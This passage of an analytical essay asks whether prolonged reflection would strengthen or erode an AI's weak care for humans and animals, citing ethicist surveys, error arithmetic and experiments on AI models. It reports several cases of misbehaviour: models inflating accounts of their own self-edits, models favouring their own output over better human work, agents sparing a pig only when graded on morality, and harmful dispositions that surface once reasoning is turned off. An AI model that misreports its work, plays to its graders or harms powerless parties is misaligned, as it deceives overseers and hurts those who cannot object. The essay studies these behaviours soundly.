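| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Ate no mammal meat at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Thought a typical professor needn't give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Average share of income a typical professor should give | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
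| Average share of income they gave in 2008 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

The two averages leave out people who answered zero. Ethicists were three times as likely as non-philosophers to condemn eating meat, but more than a third of them had eaten it at their last evening meal. They also set a higher standard for giving but gave about as much as non-philosophers. The correlation between the share people recommended giving and the share they gave was 0.62 for non-philosophers and 0.33 for ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Rust also offered half the people they contacted a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey. Ethicists responded at the same rate, 59%, with or without the offer.

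On voting, ethicists' opinions matched their conduct better than other professors' did. But across several studies summarised in Schwitzgebel's *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Role of the Philosopher* (2013), ethicists behaved no better overall. They were no more likely to answer students' emails, and ethics books were more likely to be missing from libraries than other philosophy books.

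The meat figures are weaker evidence against moral reflection than they look. Among ethicists, 27% of those who condemned eating meat had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the rest. If non-philosophers had condemned meat as often as ethicists did, and those who condemned it and those who didn't had kept their respective eating habits, about 34% of non-philosophers would have eaten it instead of 45%. The ethicists' 37% is close to that. The eight-point gap between ethicists and non-philosophers could also easily arise by chance in samples this small, so the survey could have missed a modest effect on diet. The charity result is harder to dismiss, although ethicists did give more than other philosophers.

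Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on the vast majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, on which ethicists held stricter opinions and reported better conduct.

Experiments can give better evidence than surveys, which can't show whether people stopped eating meat because they condemned it or condemned it because they had never liked it. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The share of larger campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who studied charity.

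For *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same researchers repeated the experiment with other classes. After one reading and a 50-minute discussion, the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among those whose purchases the researchers could track, meat fell from 30% of purchases to 23%. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who gave economics students a single lesson on meat's effects on climate and health and followed their meals for an academic year. The share of meals with meat fell by about four points, but returned to roughly its starting level within months.

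Arguments for giving have also had mixed results. Schwitzgebel and two colleagues tried several times to write one that would make research participants donate more, but failed each time, though moving stories about rescued children worked. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then offered $1,000 for an argument that succeeded, and Singer and Matthew Lindauer won. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) found in a separate experiment that a version of Singer's pond argument could persuade people to donate. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of an appeal with a picture of one needy child.

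People often do less than they conclude they should. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019), Schwitzgebel argues that most people look at what their peers do and aim to be about as good. This would explain why many effective altruists stopped at giving 10% of their income, since that was what a good member gave. On this account, the movement raised people's giving partly by changing whom they compared themselves with. An AI reflecting alone would have nobody to compare itself with, so it might stop much earlier or not at all.

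Schwitzgebel sets out an argument that the gap between ethicists' judgement and their conduct is useful, because ethicists who had to live by their doctrines would be under pressure to reject the demanding ones. Someone who had to give away most of their income if they concluded that they should would have a strong reason to avoid that conclusion. Without that pressure, ethicists can consider the idea fairly.

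The same gap between stated values and behaviour protects other people from an ethicist's mistakes. A philosopher who becomes convinced that a surgeon may kill one patient to save five will probably publish a paper about it and harm nobody. An AI built to act on its conclusions would not offer that protection. Present models also have gaps between their stated values and their behaviour, but these may not occur in the same situations as human ones.

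### How errors build up

Suppose each step in an argument is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and the conclusion needs all of them. An argument with n steps is then sound with probability

0.95ⁿ.

If each step of an argument independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct is 0.60 for ten steps and 0.08 for fifty. Someone who runs out of time after ten steps therefore has an argument that is more likely sound than not. Continuing to fifty steps, as a reasoner who never tires could, produces 2.5 mistakes on average.

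Now suppose the reasoner catches and repairs a share c of the errors. The probability becomes

(1 − 0.05·(1 − c))ⁿ.

If the reasoner catches 90% of its errors (c = 0.9), the probability that a fifty-step argument contains no uncaught error is 0.78. To keep that probability over 10,000 steps, it would have to catch 99.95% of them. More thinking can therefore make a conclusion much less reliable or only slightly less reliable, depending on whether the reasoner can detect mistakes. A second checker helps only with errors the first one misses, and copies of one AI tend to miss the same ones.

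Errors in real arguments matter less than this suggests, because a conclusion may have several independent lines of support and can be true even if an argument for it is bad. People also look harder for mistakes when they dislike where an argument is going, so a single c doesn't describe their checking well. If they caught nine in ten errors in arguments they disliked and none in arguments they liked, a fifty-step argument they disliked would be ten times as likely to be sound as one they liked.

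An agent that knows these odds might still act. Suppose a fifty-step argument recommends a project that would do 1,000 units of good, compared with one unit for an ordinary charity. An agent that values good linearly multiplies 1,000 by the roughly 0.077 probability that the argument is right, gets about 77, and goes ahead. If the project would do 1,000 units of harm when the argument is wrong, its expected value is about −846. But the argument may not cover that harm, and an agent that considered only the benefits it had reasoned its way to would leave it out.

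### Checking a proof and checking a moral claim

In September 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, they worked for about 88 hours, or roughly 100 agent-years in total. They sent one another 2.7 million messages. If one step in twenty were wrong, that much unchecked reasoning would be worthless. The agents proved that the equations can "blow up" to infinite speeds, and OpenAI checked every step of the proof with a program called Lean.

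AI models have also become more reliable between checks. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Antonio Auffinger says they made things up all the time a year earlier but can now sustain long arguments without going off track.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to choose the statement. As Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the agents' proof used a contrived outside force on the fluid. The official version of the problem allowed this, but most specialists wanted to know what happens without an outside force. Three mathematicians soon proved that the agents' method could never work without one. An AI with a formal definition of human welfare could likewise prove something about the definition without answering any question that people who care about welfare meant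 to ask.

Some moral philosophy is already mathematical. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of possible populations can meet all of a short list of conditions that most people find hard to give up. A computer could check such a proof, but that would not settle which condition to abandon.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Benchmarks can hide this gap. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that benchmarks favour tasks that evaluators can specify precisely and grade automatically, so they can overstate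 or understate what AI can do in practice.

Moral reasoning is harder to check than a research paper. Experts could at least recognise that the papers were bad, and other researchers can rerun a doubtful experiment. Many ethicists would reject one another's conclusions even when the reasoning was careful. Developers have the same difficulty in training, because they can reward a model for a proof that Lean accepts, but for a moral argument they can only reward what a grader finds convincing.

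Most moral arguments mix steps of different kinds. Imagine one with fifty steps, forty of them factual or logical and ten of them about what matters. If the reasoner catches nine errors in ten among the first forty and none among the last ten, the whole argument survives with probability

0.995⁴⁰ × 0.95¹⁰,

or about 0.49. Perfect checking of the forty would raise this only to 0.60. Beyond that, extra computing power helps only if something can catch mistakes in the other ten.

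Intuitions about particular cases could catch some errors in moral reasoning. A philosopher can test a principle against these intuitions much as a programmer tests code on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. If the principle implies that a doctor should kill a healthy visitor for his organs, something has probably gone wrong. An AI that had learned human intuitions from text could test a principle against a million cases, far more than any philosopher could. But Peter Singer's argument for helping distant strangers rejects the intuition that distance matters, so someone has to decide which intuitions are tests and which are mistakes. Human intuitions also developed in small groups and offer little guidance about a trillion digital minds. And if the AI revises its intuitions as it reflects, it also changes the tests it uses to check its principles.

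Coherence is easier for an AI to check alone, because it can find two conflicting commitments without asking anyone. But it can't learn from the conflict which commitment to drop.

Consent is a check on an AI's moral reasoning that doesn't depend on the reasoning itself. Suppose an AI concludes that people would be happier without their memories of grief. It can ask them, and if they refuse, it can drop the plan without anyone having to find the faulty step. This works even when the error is in the AI's idea of happiness, where the AI is least likely to look. But a refusal can also block a good plan, and slaveholders did not consent to abolition. Hens and people not yet born can't answer at all, and a persuasive AI might get people to agree in a way that means very little. Consent is therefore most useful for deciding what an AI may do to people who understand the proposal and can turn it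 down, and much less useful for working out how much a hen's welfare counts.

If these methods together caught half the errors in the ten steps about what matters, the argument's chance of surviving would rise from 0.49 to 0.64. Nobody knows what share they would actually catch. Measuring it would require a set of moral questions with agreed answers, including some of the strange questions for which an AI would most need these methods.

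### Would more thinking lead to extremes or to better objections?

A pessimist can point out that an AI with 100 agent-years to spend each week would not have to stop for everyday life while riding the "crazy train", effective altruists' term for following moral arguments to increasingly strange conclusions. It could also follow many such arguments at once. Suppose 10,000 agents each develop a different unsound moral argument, and one in a thousand gets past every available check. About ten would then look flawless, whereas a philosopher who studied a hundred arguments over a career would probably never meet one like that. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean would have rejected all ten. If the AI acted on whichever of the ten promised the most good, it would tend to pick one whose errors exaggerated the benefits.

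An optimist can reply that people often go wrong because they stop reasoning too soon. Lawmakers in Bentham's day, for example, never examined the supposed harms of sex between men. A student may hear an exciting argument in twenty minutes and not meet the best objection to it for years. An AI could look for that objection and the reply to it the same afternoon.

More thinking helps only if the agent's values give weight to the objections it finds. Most people would refuse to keep playing the game Cowen put to Bankman-Fried once they saw that it almost certainly ends in ruin, but an agent that cares only about expected value can understand the calculation perfectly and still keep playing.

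The optimist also assumes that the AI would spend its extra time on moral questions. Effective altruists spent years on them because they wanted to do good. An AI that gave human welfare a weight of one billionth might give it a billionth of its thinking, which would be about three seconds of the 880,000 agent-hours that went into Navier–Stokes. The AI might think about welfare for longer if it disliked inconsistency for its own sake, or if its developers asked it to. Otherwise, lack of attention could limit care more in an AI with enormous capacity than it does in humans, because the AI would use that capacity for its other aims.

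More time and attention should make an AI's factual and logical steps more reliable than a person's, and many of the steps on which effective altruists changed their minds were of these kinds. The extra capacity doesn't offer similar assurance about judgments of what matters, because a long argument about those mostly takes the reasoner further from cases where anyone could notice a mistake.

### Idealised values and the long reflection

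In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith examines idealizing subjectivism, the view that the right answer for each agent is whatever it would value after ideal reflection. If this view were right, a moral conclusion would need no outside check, and 100 agent-years of good reflection would bring an AI closer to the correct answer almost by definition. Carlsmith says the view had been something like his best guess about the nature of value, but he sees problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

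The view is circular because deciding what counts as an ideal version of a person already takes values. Knowing more facts seems a clear improvement, but it is less clear whether the ideal version would be less angry or would no longer fear death. The result may also be indeterminate, since two reasonable ways of idealising the same person, or the same arguments in a different order, can lead to different values. The view also makes people too passive, because it treats their values as facts to discover, when they partly have to decide who to become.

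Carlsmith concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, idealisation can't supply the authoritative standard that people want from it. People can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much to trust a way of reflecting. So if an AI cares only weakly, one way of reflecting might strengthen that care and another might eliminate it, without either being mistaken.

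An AI or its developers could at least use spare capacity to test how much its conclusions depend on the order in which it considers arguments. They could run the same reflection 1,000 times with the arguments in different orders. If 990 runs ended with the AI still wanting humans to survive, its care would be fairly robust. If only 500 did, humanity's fate would depend on the order of the arguments. Agreement among copies that share the same errors is weak evidence of moral truth, but it is suitable for predicting where this particular AI would end up.

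A "long reflection" would guard against acting too early. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophes that could end its future, then take as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, to work out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible. People would have far more time to think but much less freedom to act on their conclusions. An error partway through a long argument would do little damage if nobody acted on the conclusion until others had spent decades looking for mistakes.

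At the Navier–Stokes rate, 10,000 AI agents would put 1,000 agent-years into a long reflection in about 37 days, but they would work in parallel, so no agent would have run for longer than that. Some mistakes appear only over time, as people live under an arrangement, raise children under it and discover what they resent. Consent also takes time, because the people whose consent matters have to understand what the agents have concluded.

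The economist Robin Hanson has objected that keeping everyone from acting for so long would take a world government powerful enough to be dangerous itself. A group of AIs would have a similar problem if any of them could gain by moving first, and Christiano's warring AIs might not be able to risk even a short delay. An AI without rivals would lose little by waiting. If it expected to use its resources for a billion years, a pause of 1,000 years would reduce what it could achieve by about a millionth. But an AI that gave human welfare a weight of one billionth would give up 1,000 times less than that for humans' sake, so it would probably wait only if it thought it might be wrong about its own aims.

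## What happens when present AI models reflect, alone or in groups?

Researchers have given present AI models small reflection tasks, such as rewriting their own instructions, thinking for a few hundred words before acting, or discussing a dilemma for six rounds. The models mostly had no critics or reputation to protect, and worked alone or with copies of themselves. Nobody has observed an AI reflecting on its own values for 1,000 agent-years.

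### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A system prompt is text given to a language model before a conversation to tell it how to behave. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt and let each write its own. The model drafted a prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself using the draft, then adopted the draft or wrote another. It could keep revising or declare that it had finished. One instruction told the model that it had no assigned goal, another told it to make itself happier, and a third told it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model had three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54, and most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

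Stroganov later checked whether the changes in the "make yourself better" runs were improvements. The model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the older prompt and once with the newer one. Then, using the older prompt, the model picked the answer it judged better without knowing which prompt had produced each. A verdict counted only if the model repeated it with the answers in the opposite order.

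| Model | Runs it chose to end | Drafts it rejected | Newer prompt better | Older prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
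| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rounds, and it still didn't finish. In one round, the model mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced", but its output described a remarkable evolution in empathy and cultural insight. Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to a list and described the result as a genuine step forward. GPT-5.1's prompts grew longer and its answers got worse, which it didn't detect.

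The two Claude models were better at stopping their revisions than at improving their prompts. Most of their successes came from the first prompt they wrote, which was compared with having no prompt. Together they made only six later changes, of which two were better, two were worse and two made no distinguishable difference.

None of the models considered that a draft might have looked better by luck. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and explanations and found no case of a model repeating a test to see whether the result held up. When an AI reflects on its values, accidental changes like these could add up. Suppose it randomly raises or lowers the weight it gives to care by a factor of 1.1 in each round, and keeps every change. After 100 rounds, the weight will typically have risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.6, with no good argument for the change. If effective altruists rewrote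 their principles that often, their colleagues would ask them why.

The values in the prompts were more stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt onwards, and were still in GPT-4o's prompts after 100 revisions. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from the runs without a goal for words about domination, manipulation, deception and seeking power, and found none.

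This is weaker evidence of stable values than it may seem. Only the prompts changed, so whatever training had put into the models' weights stayed there. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's answers were closer to its own later prompts than to any other model's values. The models seem to have been describing values they already had. Apart from the check on answers, Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, which may not match what the models would do.

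One Claude Sonnet run shows how reflection can simplify values. The prompt shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The model had treated its instructions for applying these values as overhead and removed them. This resembles the systematising of values that Ngo describes. The final prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness. That probably made little difference, because the trained weights still produced a helpful assistant, but an AI that could edit its weights might delete something it needed.

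The goal of the reflection also affected whom the prompts mentioned. When models were trying to make themselves better, 99% of their prompts mentioned the user, compared with 31% when they were trying to make themselves happier. Mentions of people in general were much rarer to begin with and stayed at about the same rate. The result suggests that an AI reflecting for its own benefit may not think much about the people it serves, though a model that leaves users out of a prompt won't necessarily treat them worse.

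### Models as judges of their own work

Stroganov's experiment used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are far more capable but still have trouble judging their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

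Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, which combines results from many tests. But when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. So general ability isn't a good guide to how well a model will do on work that needs judgement. The project's earlier round used 11 tasks, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists the leaders in that round as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which also averaged 65%.

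People are also lenient with their own arguments, as Trouche and Mercier's participants were, but an Epoch researcher who is too fond of a first draft has an editor. The models' preference for their own work became apparent only because someone at Epoch could compare that work with a better human version. An AI reflecting alone on how much strangers matter would have no better version to compare with its own, and might not recognise one as better if it did. This evidence is indirect, because none of Epoch's tasks was about ethics. Models may also well learn to criticise themselves as they improve.

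Developers could also train a model on its own judgments of its moral arguments. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment that did this and made models more decisive but also more easily swayed. One test measured how often a model accepted the user's framing of a situation. In one of the trained models, each additional 100 words of thinking was associated with 1.48 times the odds of accepting that framing, so 300 more words went with more than three times the odds. The original model showed no clear pattern. Longer thinking may not have caused the agreement, since some questions could call for both. Still, a model that is more likely to accept the user's framing when it thinks longer is a poor substitute for a critic.

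### Thinking before acting

Moral reflection in effective altruism affected other people only when effective altruists acted on it. Ethics professors' conduct often didn't match their opinions, and AI models have a similar gap between the opinions they state and what they do.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) wrote 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each, they asked a model which of ten values, such as benevolence, security and achievement, the advice should encourage. The model then wrote its advice, either straight away or after reasoning in four steps. Another model judged which values the advice had encouraged, and the researchers compared these with the values the first model had endorsed.

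A perfect match would score 1, and random guessing scored about 0.3. On 500 situations, GPT-4o scored 0.453 when it answered straight away and 0.415 when it reasoned first. The scores of a small Llama model and a small Qwen model fell by similar amounts, while Gemini-3-Flash's rose from 0.477 to 0.498. The three models that got worse lost 23% to 31% of their margin over random guessing.

GPT-4o often said that advice should encourage benevolence, but its advice matched that endorsement hardly better than chance. When its reasoning mentioned achievement or power, the final advice often left those values out, but it was more likely to keep universalism, which covers concern for everyone's welfare. So the mismatch doesn't mean that reasoning made GPT-4o selfish. Giving advice is also a mild sort of action that requires no sacrifice from the model. And the judging model agreed with human annotators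 only fairly well, so some of the mismatch is measurement error.

Rakshit and colleagues got better results by having other agents compare the advice with the intended values and rewrite it where the two differed. Correcting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning that led to it.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes two models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo-3, that tended to act against their own moral judgement. Asking them to consider what was at stake moved their choices back towards that judgement, more than an equally long task unrelated to morality did. Llama had about 30% as many violations as after the unrelated task, and OLMo about 72% as many. Most of OLMo's decisions followed incomplete reasoning because it ran out of space. In OLMo, naming the relevant norm was enough to produce about a third of the effect (plausible range 18% to 64%).

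These results can be reconciled. In *Principled Under Pressure*, the model had a definite judgement about one choice, and thinking reminded it of that judgement. Rakshit and colleagues' models had to maintain a mixture of up to ten values while giving open-ended advice, and more reasoning gave them more chances to change the mixture. If that is the explanation, a short reflection may help an AI act on a concern it has already settled, but help less with one that competes with many others.

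Reflection can also hide a change in a model's inclinations. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models further on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model behave worse in general. Kaplan then tested whether the models sought more resources than they needed, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests.

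Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before it answers, got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice in its training data grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which does reason first, seemed unaffected until 90% of the data was harmful. But measurements showed its internal activity changing steadily, and when Kaplan switched off its reasoning, its answers got steadily worse too.

On an optimistic reading, the model had acquired a bad inclination and reflection kept it from acting on it. Its written reasoning was about as well behaved as its answers, so the answers don't seem to have concealed harmful plans. But when Kaplan replaced the reasoning with meaningless text, this appeared to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did. If that uncertain estimate is right, some of what looked like good judgement came from the pause before answering rather than from reasoning. The correction also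 stopped working when the harmful share became large enough. And since operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, a model that behaves well only after reasoning will sometimes have to answer without enough of it.

### Groups that accept more harm

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* that discussion between copies of one model changes their moral judgements in a consistent direction, even though the copies share most of their errors.

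In one experiment, six models considered a set of moral dilemmas in which harming a few people would help more people. Each model, working alone, first rated the harmful act from 1 (least acceptable) to 7 (most acceptable). Then two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement. Finally, each copy reflected privately and gave a final rating.

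In personal dilemmas, where someone must harm a victim directly, for instance by pushing them to their death to save five others, groups rated the act as more acceptable than single models did. The estimated shift was 0.594 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group. If a model alone rated an act above the midpoint 30% of the time, a group would do so about 44% of the time. In impersonal dilemmas, where the harm results from something like flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly.

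All six models showed the shift, though GPT-4.1 showed it clearly only in groups of three. Gemma 3 had the largest shift, at 1.65. Averaging can't explain the shift, because the average of several copies' opinions should be about the same as one copy's opinion. Something in the discussion changed the models' answers, but it may have been the extra thinking rather than the presence of other copies, since the groups had six rounds to reconsider. The instruction to agree may also have mattered.

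Human groups also show this tendency, which psychologists call the utilitarian boost. Proposed explanations include that being with others reduces stress and that feeling connected to them makes people readier to sacrifice one person for many. In a 2025 study that Keshmirian and colleagues discuss, Marta Rokosz and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes with dilemmas that varied both whether an act would do more good than harm and whether it would break a moral rule. If groups pay more attention to consequences, their answers should depend more on the balance of good and harm. If they care less about rules, their answers should depend less on whether the act breaks one. If they are keener to act, they should favour acting more in every type of dilemma. Rokosz and colleagues found that greater attention to consequences explained the whole shift in humans.

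The models were less uniform. The combined results for all six looked somewhat like the human pattern, although the main result barely reached statistical significance. But groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best results. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more willing to maximise overall welfare in some dilemmas, but also more accepting of choices with the worst outcomes, which greater attention to consequences would not explain. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that models reach the same result as human groups in various ways, including through weaker regard for norms and greater impartiality between strangers and people close to them.

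The evidence that groups are more impartial is shaky. Keshmirian and colleagues report that impartiality rose in groups when they pooled the models' results. But when they analyzed each model separately, every statistically significant estimate for impartiality was negative, while five models had significant positive estimates for accepting harm as a means to a good end. If a positive estimate means "more in groups", as it does in their main results, then groups became less impartial and more willing to harm people. The finding that groups have less regard for norms is better supported.

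A utilitarian boost changes how a group cares about people, but it could leave how much the group cares unchanged. A group that sacrifices one person to save five may care about all six as much as before, but it no longer treats the one as off limits. This could still be very bad for humans, who would be the minority if a group of AIs were weighing eight billion people against trillions of possible digital minds.

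Effective altruists would show the human version of this tendency when they talk among themselves, but they also had to live among people who don't accept adding up lives as a way to decide. Copies of a model in a closed discussion have no outsider to object that the man on the bridge is somebody's father. But discussion doesn't always work against the weakest party. Keshmirian and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ayumi Ueshima and colleagues (2021), in which discussing how to divide limited resources made people's choices more favourable to whoever would be worst off.

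### Agreement and drift in longer conversations

Present models often agree with one another too easily to act as critics. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports 362 debates, each with a neutral moderator, between agents using the same small Llama model. Nobody told the agents to reach a consensus, but they usually finished with similar positions, and seven-round debates ended in more agreement than three-round ones. Effective altruists, by contrast, remained divided on longtermism after years of argument. Their disagreement is frustrating because it leaves the question unsettled, but it also keeps many people looking for mistakes.

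Models can lose information as they reach agreement. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines two ways this happens when models deliberate: facts drop out of the discussion, and different positions become alike. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that groups can develop a collective bias on tasks such as recommending investments, and that mixing different kinds of agent reduces it. This supports giving an AI critics unlike itself, although investment decisions are very different from ethical ones.

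*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that the format of a debate influenced AI models' verdicts even when the models were different. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. So whoever decides who speaks when has some influence over what a group of reflecting AIs concludes, even without making an argument.

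Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, looked for changes over a series of conversations. They created 1,238 characters based on respondents to the World Values Survey, and had three models play them in 3,895 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Each character had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival and security to self-expression. After each conversation, the model stored a summary, including any change of mind, and read it before the next one.

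By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% to 6.4% of characters drifted, depending on the model. But more than half of the characters had failed to express their assigned values from the start. Many may have been stable because the model was already expressing its own outlook instead of theirs. The measure may also miss some drift, because it compares a character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. Characters had about six conversations on average, so the first two made up roughly a third of the history.

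The models were worst at playing moderate characters. About 20% of the characters were supposed to be in the middle on both scales, but by the end only 13% of GPT-4o's were, and about 7% of the other two models'. Having copies play different people would therefore give a reflecting AI less varied critics than the assigned characters suggest. In a smaller test, leaving out the characters' age, religion, country and other personal details raised how often GPT-4o expressed the assigned values from 44% to 71% of the time.

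Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. When two instances of the model could talk to each other about anything, they tended to move from philosophical questions about consciousness to effusive gratitude, and then to spiritual themes, emoji and a kind of meditative silence. Anthropic hadn't intentionally trained the model to do this. Jake Eaton described the conversations as a feedback loop in his introduction to *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish.

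Scott Alexander offers a partial explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* on Astral Codex Ten. When an AI repeatedly copies a picture, a small bias in each copy can build up until the result is a caricature. Two Claudes could amplify a slight interest in spirituality in the same way, because each reply builds on the last, whereas a human partner would probably change the subject. If each turn made the conversation 10% more mystical, it would be about twice as mystical after seven turns and about 17 times as mystical after 30.

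Instances that were allowed to end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns, according to a passage from the system card that Nautilus reproduces. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but hadn't reached the bliss. In this case, stopping early, even voluntarily, kept a small tendency from taking over the conversation.

What models end up discussing also varies from model to model, even when they have the same developer and the same freedom. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72% of conversations, and for Opus 4, in about 35%. Opus 4.6 most often talked about performativity, and Haiku 4.5 about the conversation itself.

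None of this shows that the models came to care more about anyone. A model gives up nothing by thanking a copy of itself, and nobody in the conversations needed anything.

### Care for a party that can't object

*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to testing weak care, because a model has to give something up to act on that care. AI agents drive tractors to make deliveries, and sometimes an animal is in the way. Driving over it carries no penalty, while going around it uses extra fuel. One version of the instructions is neutral, and the other tells the agents that the evaluation will cover deliveries, teamwork and whether they conduct themselves as moral agents.

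All six reasoning models spared more animals when morality counted towards their evaluation. Under those instructions, one model decided to use two extra units of fuel to avoid hurting a pig, because a moral agent would do so. In the same situation under neutral instructions, it reasoned that the pig was just an obstacle and drove on. Another model considered that it might be supposed to avoid animals, but killed the pig after noticing that the instructions mentioned no penalty.

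The neutral instructions removed any penalty for harm, and the models' own concern for the animal often wasn't enough to make them spend two units of fuel to spare it. This fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that models can become very responsive to what they think a grader wants. Even when the evaluation included morality, the models killed wild animals more often than other animals, so they seem to have expected sparing wild animals to count less in their favour.

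A model could care about real pigs and still crush one that exists only as a line in a game, as many kind people do when they play video games. So the result under neutral instructions may underestimate the models' concern for animals. But the reasoning under the other instructions is not very encouraging either, because it started from the evaluation and then got to the pig, whereas effective altruists who gave up meat had mostly started from the animal.

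Training can change a model's apparent concern for animals without any reflection. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers instilled compassion for animals in a model. Later training in general helpfulness eroded it more than training in programming did. Part of the drop may come from how they measured compassion. In one example, a model scored zero for suggesting sandwich recipes with meat and making no moral comment, but a helpful assistant might leave out the comment because the user only wanted recipes. Still, anyone who sees a model's concern change over time has to rule out the developer's training before crediting reflection.

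*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests five leading models on 100 moral scenarios, with their reasoning switched on and off. Because each model's weights stay fixed, any consistent difference within a model should come mostly from the reasoning. But this compares a little thinking with almost none, whereas people usually took years to become committed effective altruists.

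No published study appears to have measured whether a model's weak care for a powerless party grows, shrinks or shifts to something else over long reflection. In the tractor experiment, helping a powerless party means giving something up, but the model makes each choice in moments. Stroganov's longest run had 101 rounds of revision, but the model never had to give anything up for anyone.

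## What can the movement's history predict about weak care in an AI?

Nobody has yet measured what long reflection does to weak care in an AI, so any forecast has to rely on indirect evidence, such as effective altruism's history. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives a rough idea of how much that history should count.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that reflection amplifies weak care in minds generally. They look at the movement and judge that its history is 1.5 times as likely if this is true as if it is false. Their new probability should be

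0.2 × 1.5/(0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8),

or about 27%. Someone who started at 5% would end up at about 7%, and someone who started at 50% would end up at 60%. The numbers are only illustrations, but with a ratio this close to 1, what people expect of an AI will depend mostly on what they expected before they heard of the movement.

### A movement picked for its result

The ratio is only 1.5, even though some members came to give away half their income, because people chose the movement as a precedent after seeing concern grow in it. Lecturers have assigned Singer's famine essay for decades. If a million people have come across its argument, and about 2,000 of them became highly committed members, then one person in 500 showed the growth in concern that the hopeful analogy requires. An AI that meets the argument may be more like a random member of the million, most of whom changed little.

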